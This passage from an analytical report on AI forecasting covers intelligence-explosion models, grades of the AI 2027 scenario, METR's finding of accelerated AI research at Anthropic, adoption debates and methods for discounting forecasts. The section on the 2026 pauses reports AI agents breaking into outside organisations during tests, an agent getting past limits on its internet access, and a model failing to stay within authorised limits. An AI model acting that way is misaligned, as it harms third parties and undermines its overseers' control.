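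An elasticity of exactly 1 weakens the loop but does not cap it. If *λ* applies to labour and compute combined, and labour has half the weight, labour's effective exponent falls from 1.40 to 0.70. This is below *β*, which is 1.01, so there is no explosion. An explosion would require labour to have a weight of more than 72 per cent.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in 2025, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their two models gave conflicting results. In the basic model, compute and labour are good substitutes. In the second, which accounts for how large the leading AI systems have become, extra labour is of little use without extra compute. Whether an explosion is possible depends on which model is right, and four companies over a decade provide too little data to choose between them.

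The dispute is about what researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can test ideas on small models, better software reduces the compute each test needs, and compute isn't much of an obstacle. If they have to test ideas at close to full size, more efficient software doesn't help, because the largest systems grow as fast as efficiency improves. A company that could run 20 near-full-size experiments a year before the software improved could still run only 20 afterwards.

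Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. They say that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and a large AI workforce might find better ways to do this. A simple friction discount leaves out good surprises like this, though nobody has yet shown that this one would be enough.

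Training data could be another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly solved this by having AI systems attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are right. AI research is also fairly easy to check, since a system can test a change and measure the result. Fields such as biology may depend on slower, more expensive tests, so AI could improve quickly at AI research while remaining short of data in other fields.

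### Tasks that AI can't do

The equation also assumes that AI does all of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, humans always do some of the tasks, though their share can keep shrinking. Tadepalli separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, which is how much work each unit of compute does on those tasks.

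If AI becomes more efficient but takes over no new tasks, the tasks left to humans limit output, as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour then raises output only to about 370 times what the humans could produce alone. This limit is much higher than the tenfold one in Amdahl's law because the humans all move to the remaining tasks, and because extra work on the automated tasks can partly make up for a shortage of work on the human ones. Output can keep growing past this limit only if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking.

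If only capability improved, the same compute would have to cover more and more tasks. AI would be able to do nearly everything, but there wouldn't be enough of it to do everything quickly. An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and very fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

Tadepalli calculates a returns ratio like *r* for both efficiency and capability. The efficiency ratio is the growth rate of efficiency (0.92) divided by the growth rate of research labour (0.86), which gives 1.07. The capability ratio, which he bases mainly on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, is 3.45. Both are above 1, so his central estimates imply an explosion, but only just. The 95 per cent intervals are 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

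Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from the ranges in the published evidence. Efficiency was fast enough in 56 per cent of them, capability in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. The chance of meeting both conditions is lower than the chance of meeting either one, as it is when several parts must all be ready. He says that 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to span the evidence.

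Most of the uncertainty comes from efficiency growth. One of his sources implies that the compute AI needs for the same performance falls by a factor of 3.2 each year. Another, which counts only the improvements that help at every scale, implies a gain of about 9 per cent a year. The ratio is about 1.4 with the first figure and 0.1 with the second. This disagreement is so large that modelling the remaining frictions more carefully makes little difference.

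The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so an explosion may be harder than his figures suggest. It treats an AI with better research judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency, although such an AI might find ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would.

### Which frictions prevent an explosion?

A friction can prevent an explosion if it gets stronger as AI improves, while one that reduces progress by a constant proportion only postpones it. Li and colleagues give an example in which people redirect some of the AI workforce from making AI more capable to other work, such as safety. If they redirect half of it from the start, the explosion comes after about 44 months instead of 16.65. If they instead redirect a share that starts smaller but grows, reaching 47 per cent when AI is ten times as capable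 and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times as capable, growth stays exponential and never accelerates.

Diminishing returns make each improvement harder than the last, and they prevent an explosion if *r* is 1 or less. A shortage of compute for experiments prevents one if labour can't replace compute. Tasks that only humans can do prevent one if their share stops shrinking or shrinks too slowly. Even if one of these frictions prevents an explosion, AI could still improve a great deal, but at a steady or falling rate.

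A fixed deployment delay is unusual because it removes the infinity from the equation but only postpones a thousandfold improvement. If compute and labour are good substitutes, a shortage of compute also only postpones it. Random timing mainly makes the date less certain, and if the steps are large, it also makes the average date later. Uncertainty about *r* makes the date far more uncertain than random timing does, and also leaves open whether there will be an explosion at all.

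Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion could happen by a coherent path that fits the existing evidence. The friction argument applies more strongly to their figure of 17 months than to that conclusion. The calculation leaves out deployment delay, limits on compute and data, and any task that AI still can't do, all of which would lengthen the estimate. A higher *r* or an early run of luck could shorten it, so 17 months isn't a minimum, but most of the frictions that researchers have identified so far would delay an explosion.

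## How have recent AI forecasts fared?

The first famous forecast about AI was also one of the worst. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed bringing ten people to Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. Armstrong was referring to this group when he wrote about researchers who expected a significant advance in one summer. Later forecasters allowed more time. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for AI that performs about as well as a human mind. The experts disagreed considerably, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction in both groups was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Many of the early predictions clearly overshot, but a prediction of 15 to 25 years made in 2012 can't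 be judged yet, because it refers to a date between 2027 and 2037.

Recent forecasters have also made predictions for only a year or two ahead, and we can already check many of these.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. It includes enough numbers for others to check. Most of the writers belong to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that later graded its own scenario.

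AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as in the scenario. For example, the scenario had a leading company reaching a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after the scenario came out. OpenAI, which was worth $300 billion when it came out, reached $500 billion in October, after about six months, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

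In February 2026 the overall figure was about 65 per cent. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within each category before combining the categories. Treating all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

Individual results varied a lot. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted a rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

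The worst grade, 17 per cent, was for how much AI speeds up AI software research. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers attributed this mostly to a revised estimate of the starting point. Suppose a driver thinks he is at mile 30 and expects to reach mile 50 within an hour. After an hour he is at mile 33, but he learns that he started at mile 20. He has driven 13 of the expected 20 miles, or 65 per cent, but measured from mile 30 he seems to have driven only 3, or 15 per cent.

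The AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026 and to between 70 and 90 per cent in August. Some of that rise may come from a change in the grading. In August the group dropped its old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, and removing a result as bad as SWE-bench's would raise the average even if nothing else had changed.

All of these grades are below 1, which looks like a modest overshoot. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario placed 21 months after publication would take 32 months. But 2027 was only the year its writers thought most likely for human-level AI, and their median dates were later. When events can be late by much more than they can be early, a scenario built on the most likely date will usually place them too soon, as with the ten-step project whose planner added up the most likely durations. The overshoot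 is therefore better evidence about the scenario than about its writers' beliefs.

The grades for 2025 also covered the easier part of the forecast. Its dramatic predictions depend on AI speeding up AI research, which the scenario places mostly in 2027.

### The news from Anthropic

The first detailed evidence about that feedback loop came on 5 November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to Bot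 Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate (about 2 to the power of 0.8). On this measure, AI progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of their model.

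Other forecasters had also been too cautious. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster writes that he had expected AI to manage easy-to-check tasks about four times as long as those in METR's standard tests, but the real figure seemed to be around twenty times.

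Progress was behind the scenario's schedule on most measures, then moved ahead of it on the measure that matters most to an intelligence explosion. This makes it harder to argue from the February 2026 grades that applying a constant discount to the predicted pace would correct the scenario.

The evidence has serious gaps, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny reports that different choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from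 every developer gave 1.4 times. METR's figure also relies on unreleased models. Zvi says that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump.

Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027 AI will be good enough that a company would choose it, working alone, over a team of the best human researchers without AI. One of their methods extends the recent rate of progress and gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the inputs. This method already includes the past year's ordinary obstacles, but that year's fast progress may have been partly luck. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and warns that small differences in acceleration can change the date a lot.

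### Test scores and revenue

Forecasts of AI test scores have been fairly accurate, and those that missed were more often too low than too high. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest website asked 421 people to predict what would happen in AI by the end of the year. The group had unusually high expectations of AI, and half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

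| Question | Value near the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
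| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Of the five forecasts, only the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, since it thought only 5 to 10 per cent of the questions were faulty. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the test's 500 problems, all of which models often failed. At least 59 per cent of those audited, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, so a model that hadn't seen the answers in training could hardly have scored more than 84 per cent. The forecast of 88 per cent may therefore have been unreachable for a reason that had little to do with AI's ability.

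Forecasters underestimated revenue more than anything else they forecast. The starting figure in the survey was out of date, but this explains only part of the error. Tripling the real end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion, as some of the more hopeful respondents might have done, gives only $19.2 billion.

The Forecasting Research Institute has found that specialists underestimated AI progress by larger margins. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on earlier questions) expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In a later study, most experts thought AI would not match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problems until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model seems to have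 done so by April 2025.

Friction should be weak for AI test scores because the result that counts is the best score any company achieves, so one failed training run matters little if a rival succeeds. Companies can also work directly on the skills a test measures. Neither condition holds for most things people want AI to do.

Bold predictions about AI in general did much worse. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as mostly false, while noting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The paper marks that prediction as false too, but one failure at those odds is weak evidence against him.

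### Do people work faster with AI?

In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24 per cent, and economists and machine-learning experts expected a reduction of nearly 40 per cent. But the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had reduced the time by 20 per cent.

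This is a clear overshoot because there is both a recorded forecast and a measured result. The forecasters probably thought about how quickly AI writes code and not enough about the friction, which was the time people spend giving it instructions, waiting, and checking or fixing what it wrote. That time could outweigh the gains because the programmers were already fast at this work.

The trial was small, and its tools are now very old. METR's later work found programmers working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, according to the AI Futures Project. METR thought even these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to join a study that might forbid them to use it. The 2025 result was good evidence about the tools of early 2025, but a forecast that treated it as a lasting limit would have underestimated later speedups.

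Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In one survey, the median respondent said a model released in September 2025 made them 1.25 times as fast. In April 2026, the average answer for a newer model was 4 times. METR's November report puts the figure at about 12 times for employees using the most capable internal model, based on informal polls and interviews.

The AI Futures Project argued in August that employees' exaggeration couldn't explain the growth unless the exaggeration was growing too. This is reasonable, but the exaggeration may have grown. The first survey selected heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the two surveys used different kinds of average. Participants in METR's trial were also wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

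Even if the employees are right, workers who are 12 times as productive should increase the pace of progress by much more than 1.7 times, unless other parts of the work stay slow. The two figures are consistent with Amdahl's law. If AI makes 45 hours of a 100-hour job 12 times faster, the whole job still takes almost 59 hours, which is 1.7 times as fast. A forecast based only on the twelvefold gain would have been far too high, and one based only on the 2025 trial would have predicted no gain.

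### The dispute over adoption

American firms have taken up AI quickly but not universally. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7 per cent were using it to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 5.4 per cent in February 2024. Firms' plans pointed to about 6.6 per cent by that autumn, but the actual share was about 6 per cent. By August 2025 it was a little under 10 per cent. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, which produced higher figures that aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share on this new question had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months.

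In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, over decades, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the slow adopters are mostly the people who matter least to the forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning in high-stakes decisions about individuals, such as predicting which offenders will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals had good reason to be careful, since one widely used tool for detecting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users set the speed of adoption, not the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions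 and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. But a doctor who asks ChatGPT to look over a treatment plan still makes the decision, so these surveys show that AI can enter a cautious profession very fast without showing that the profession will soon let it work alone.

They also disagree about how to measure use. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, because the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It prefers to measure how much people pay. Revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025, which supports its side, but a company can earn a lot from a few heavy users while most firms hardly use its product. The Census figures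 don't capture how heavily each firm uses AI, because a firm counts once whether it has automated a whole department or one employee writes letters with a chatbot.

Another argument is that AI learns slowly when it has to practise in the real world. A program can teach itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades. Each round of improvement needed more driving, and nobody could safely put thousands of cars that drove badly on the road. The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It concludes that AI takes longer because it learns less from each hour of experience, and that this could improve.

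That answers only half of the objection, because the software must also be shown to drive safely. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident for every 80 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to cover about 240 million miles without a fatal accident before we could be 95 per cent confident that it was safer than human drivers, however quickly the software had learned. Regulators might accept other evidence, such as minor crashes, but gathering it would still take a lot of driving.

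Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about medicine and economic policy, where new knowledge often requires experiments on people. The AI Futures Project replies that some people learn a great deal about society from reading history, and that an AI with hundreds of millions of conversations a day has plenty to learn from. This may be true of what people think and want, but it is less convincing for a new drug, because its side effects won't appear in any conversation until somebody has taken it.

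The most important disagreement is about the AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI researchers crowd around fashionable ideas, so more papers may not mean more progress. They expect automation of research to increase gradually, without a sudden moment when AI begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project accepts that conformity could slow research and that nothing sudden has to happen, since even very fast growth is continuous. But its forecast requires quick adoption only by the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. The companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products.

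The evidence from Anthropic favours the AI Futures Project on this point. METR found that the company was using its own models heavily enough to speed up its research when barely a fifth of American firms used AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deploying it, so they don't depend directly on how fast companies develop it. A forecaster who correctly expected AI research to speed up early could therefore still be wrong to expect the rest of the economy to change as quickly.

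### The pauses of 2026

Deliberate slowdowns are a different kind of friction, and their first real test came in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were still under test, which also counts against the claim that risks come mainly from deployment. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. On 31 August it reported that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

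The response grew in September. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. *The Indian Express* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but that President Trump and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, did not. On the 20th, an OpenAI agent in training got past limits on its internet access. OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. By the end of the month, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

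Armstrong expected opponents to work against dramatic changes, as they did with the bomber. In this case, the people building the technology worked against the change themselves.

So far, the delay seems small. According to Zvi in *AI #195*, OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market in November, so the public waited only a month or two longer than planned for a new version. Anthropic completed training runs in July, in August or September, and in September or October. METR measured the company's pace during the same months and still found that it had roughly doubled. The pauses could still have had an effect that this estimate missed, because a two-week halt removes only about 4 per cent of a year's work, far too little to detect in an estimate that could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8.

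*AI 2027* came closest to forecasting this. It has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and the choice between them comes in late 2027, after evidence emerges that the leading company's AI may be working against its makers. *AI 2027* therefore included the possibility that alarming behaviour could make a company stop, but placed it about a year later than it happened and gave no probability for it.

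The AI Futures Project's numerical forecasts left out the possibility of a political slowdown. Until August 2026, its documents implied that the dates allowed for one, but the forecasters had hardly thought about it and some had assumed there would be none. The group then decided that all its dates would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer, but readers who want to know what will actually happen have to adjust for the chance of a slowdown themselves. If a forecast gives a 50 per cent chance of some kind of AI by the end of 2027 with no slowdown, and there is a one in three chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is about 33 per cent.

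### Does faster progress create more resistance?

Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that resistance to AI progress depends on how fast AI improves. If so, a fixed allowance for slowdowns would be wrong. He compares this resistance to friction in physics, which increases with the load, and gives three ways in which rapid progress could slow itself down.

The first of Leicht's three effects, and the one he thinks is weakest, is strain within the companies. A firm whose product suddenly becomes popular has to hire salespeople, lawyers and managers, and may lose the culture that produced its discoveries. The second is competition for computing power. Each year's supply depends mostly on decisions made years before, so if AI becomes very useful, its customers will need chips that researchers would otherwise have used. The third is public backlash. Weaving was automated suddenly, which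 led to violent uprisings, while farming mechanised slowly enough for people to move and find other work.

How much this matters depends on how steeply the resistance rises. Suppose each extra multiple of the old pace provokes enough resistance to take one multiple away. Progress that would otherwise have been 3 times the old pace would then be 2 times, and 9 times would become 5 times. This halves the acceleration, but progress still speeds up. To hold the pace nearly steady, as Leicht's title suggests, the resistance would have to grow much faster than progress.

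The record to November 2026 doesn't show anything that strong. Demand for AI grew enormously, yet Anthropic's models improved faster, and METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, so outsiders can't tell how close a shortage of computing power might be. Leicht concedes that his argument will persuade few people who expect AI research to accelerate itself through better software.

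Public backlash, itself a source of friction, has come more slowly than some forecasters expected. The AI Digest's respondents thought that 2 per cent of Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 per cent did. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said that its biggest predictive error was overestimating public attention to AI, although it wondered whether it had chosen a poor measure.

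Leicht expected pressure from voters who had lost work, and thought that politicians, including the Trump administration, would very likely crack down. In 2026 the companies chose to slow down after their models broke into other people's computers, while the president opposed a slowdown. The pauses support his general claim that faster progress provokes resistance, but they happened for a reason he hadn't given. They also ended quickly, perhaps because each company had to consider what its rivals would do in the meantime.

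## How much should a forecast be discounted?

No single discount suits every forecast. Cutting the pace of progress by a third in every AI forecast of early 2025 would have brought *AI 2027* closer to events, but it would have made the forecasts of AI companies' revenue, which were already much too low, even worse. The right correction depends on why a forecast is wrong. If it is too bold, obstacles in the world may have slowed the change it predicted, the forecaster may have been optimistic about his own plans or wanted somebody to approve them, or readers may have heard about it only because it was bold.

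### Optimism about one's own plans

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) introduced the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that similar projects usually ran late. Kahneman and Tversky thought it came from looking only at the project itself. A builder might ignore the risk of a strike, a late delivery or a week of storms because each is unlikely. But if there are eight such disturbances, each independent and with a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 57 per cent.

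Some researchers argue that adding time for delays rarely solves the problem, because people start from the original date and don't move far enough from it. The best-known evidence comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses.

| Date the students gave | Average days | Share who finished by then |
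|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual | 55.5 | |

On average, the students took 64 per cent longer than their best estimates, and slightly more than half missed even their worst-case dates. The average for the time they actually took is too low, because it leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

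The estimates were still useful, because students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation between estimated and actual times was 0.77). A supervisor could have multiplied every estimate by about 1.6 and got a much better average. But this wouldn't have made each student's date accurate. The worst-case dates were only a week too early on average, yet they missed by an average of 23.2 days in either direction, compared with 22.6 for the best estimates. Pushing every date back reduced the error for students who were late but increased it for those who weren't.

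Buehler and colleagues also found that the optimism disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with the present task. Just knowing that they tend to be late doesn't seem to help people much. Observers who predicted a student's finishing time overestimated it.

This limits how widely the correction applies. A company's schedule for its own product probably deserves a planning-fallacy discount, but an outsider's forecast of the same product may not. The climate modellers who were so wrong about solar power, for example, were forecasting as outsiders.

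### Forecasts that win approval

Some forecasters know that their figures are too low. Buehler and colleagues mention that promoters of large public works may deliberately give optimistic costs and dates to win political approval. Flyvbjerg has made the most prominent case that this is common. In 2002 he and two colleagues reported that almost nine in ten of 258 transport projects had cost more than estimated, and that estimates had not improved in seventy years. They argued that honest mistakes should include overestimates as well as underestimates, and should become smaller as people learn. They concluded that lying, which they called "strategic misrepresentation", was the best explanation.

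Errors that fall mostly on one side don't prove that forecasters lied. Optimists make them too, and Kahneman and Tversky say that people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalised for it. In 2013 the transport economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau pointed out that choosing projects by their estimates can also produce one-sided errors. Suppose ten roads would each cost £100 million, and honest engineers are as likely to estimate £80 million as £120 million. If the government builds only the roads with the lower estimate, every road it builds will overrun by 25 per cent, even though nobody lied and the estimates were right on average.

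It matters which explanation is true, because a fixed discount works badly against promoters who anticipate it. If a ministry adds 40 per cent to every estimate, a promoter who wants his £100 million project to appear to cost £70 million can submit £50 million, while an honest promoter's estimate of £100 million becomes £140 million. Making promoters bear part of any overrun would do more good than a larger discount, since it removes their reason to understate.

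Incentives don't always favour bold forecasts, either. A company raising money will probably quote an early date, but a contractor who pays for each week of delay will quote one they can easily meet.

### Forecasts chosen for being striking

Eliasson and Fosgerau's roads are an example of a general problem that *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named and analysed. Someone who chooses the best-looking of several options should expect to be disappointed, because the estimate for that option is more likely than the others to be too favourable. The builder who chose the best-looking of ten identical reactor designs was disappointed for this reason.

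If three options are equally good and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The problem shrinks when the options differ, since the best one then tends to be chosen for its true value rather than a lucky error. With true values one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, and with values three standard deviations apart it is 0.07. These figures come from a 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler, who named the curse. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants had alerted them to a mistake in their simulation, which gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

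Readers of forecasts face the same problem, though they may not think they are choosing anything. Suppose ten equally skilled forecasters estimate how much a technology will improve, and each is typically wrong by a factor of two. The highest forecast will be too high by a factor of about 2.9 on average, and it is the one that newspapers report.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before seeing it. The expected value beforehand is called the prior mean, *m*, and the forecast is *x*. If both the prior and the model's errors follow a normal distribution, the corrected forecast is

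*m* + *w* × (*x* − *m*), where *w* = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²)

Here *s* is the spread of outcomes that seemed plausible before seeing the model's forecast, and *e* is the model's typical error. If the model is very accurate, *w* is close to 1 and the forecast hardly changes, but as the model gets worse, *w* falls towards 0 and the forecast moves towards the prior.

Growth compounds, so it makes sense to apply the discount to the number of doublings. A forecast of a 16-fold rise is a forecast of four doublings. If the prior is centred on no change and the model's error is as large as the prior's spread, *w* is one half, so the four doublings become two and the forecast shrinks to a 4-fold rise.

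| Model error compared with prior spread | Weight on the forecast | A 16-fold rise becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.8 | 9.2-fold |
| Equal | 0.5 | 4-fold |
| Twice as large | 0.2 | 1.7-fold |

The discount depends heavily on how far one trusts the model, and people often disagree about that. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who co-wrote a similar paper a year after Smith and Winkler's, says in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method can use a group of cases to estimate how much to shrink a forecast, which is better than guessing the amount for a single case. But it requires a group of past forecasts with known results, which a forecaster of a new technology may not have.

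Shrinking the forecast to 4-fold also doesn't rule out the original figure. If the prior spread was two doublings, the chance of a rise of 16-fold or more is still 8 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent before anyone saw the model. That more than threefold increase matters to someone whose main worry is the extreme case. The average outcome is a 6.5-fold rise, because the small chance of a very large rise pulls it up.

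The model includes no friction, and its forecasts are as likely to be too low as too high, yet the bold forecast still needs a large cut. A list of dramatic failures is therefore weak evidence for Armstrong's explanation.

Shrinkage and friction imply different corrections to cautious forecasts. Shrinkage moves a forecast towards the prior, whether the forecast starts above or below it. If a technology has usually improved 8-fold over the period, a model that predicts a 2-fold improvement should be raised to 4-fold, given the same equal weights. Friction would lower it further. Evidence from solar power favours shrinkage. The midpoint, on a log scale, between the modellers' average projection for 2020 ($77) and the long-run trend ($35) is $52, which is well above the true cost of about $20 but much closer to it than the projection was.

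### Reference class forecasting

The calculation needs a prior, and Kahneman and Tversky suggested getting it from similar cases. They illustrated their procedure with a publisher who wants to predict how many copies a new book will sell:

1. Choose a reference class, such as other books on the same topic. Books by the same author may be too few, and all hardbacks may be too varied.
2. Find out how the class did. In the example, these books sell 4,000 copies on average.
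3. Make an intuitive estimate for this book. The publisher likes it and says 12,000.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict sales. If he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 per cent of the time, a rough measure is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6.
5. Keep that fraction of the distance from the average. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

An expert can object that this procedure will almost never predict a record-breaking success. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that, and replied that anyone who wants to identify the few exceptional cases has to call many ordinary ones exceptional too. That is a good reply for a publisher with a hundred books, but less comforting to someone preparing for a single event, for whom missing the exception may be much worse than a false alarm.

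New technologies also lack an obvious reference class. Kahneman and Tversky's solution was to predict a project's budget overrun rather than its cost. Two inventions may have unrelated costs, but one can still compare their overruns, since planning realistically is difficult everywhere. This works for a project with a budget and a date, but it helps less with a forecast about AI as a whole, which one person might compare with Moore's law and another with fusion power.

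*Planning for the planning fallacy* credits Kahneman and Dan Lovallo with the version that managers use, published in 2003, and Flyvbjerg with simplifying it. Flyvbjerg compares the predicted and actual costs of many past projects to find how much a planner has to add to be reasonably safe. In Kahneman and Tversky's last step, the publisher corrects estimates that are too extreme by moving a high one down and a low one up. Flyvbjerg instead corrects for optimism, adding the same percentage to the cost estimate for every project of a given type.

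The British government adopted this approach. In its 2003 guidance, the Treasury told officials to adjust explicitly for optimism, and in 2004 the Department for Transport published percentages, or "uplifts", that Flyvbjerg had worked out with the consultancy COWI. The uplift depends on how much risk of an overrun a minister will accept.

| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying in budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
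|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |

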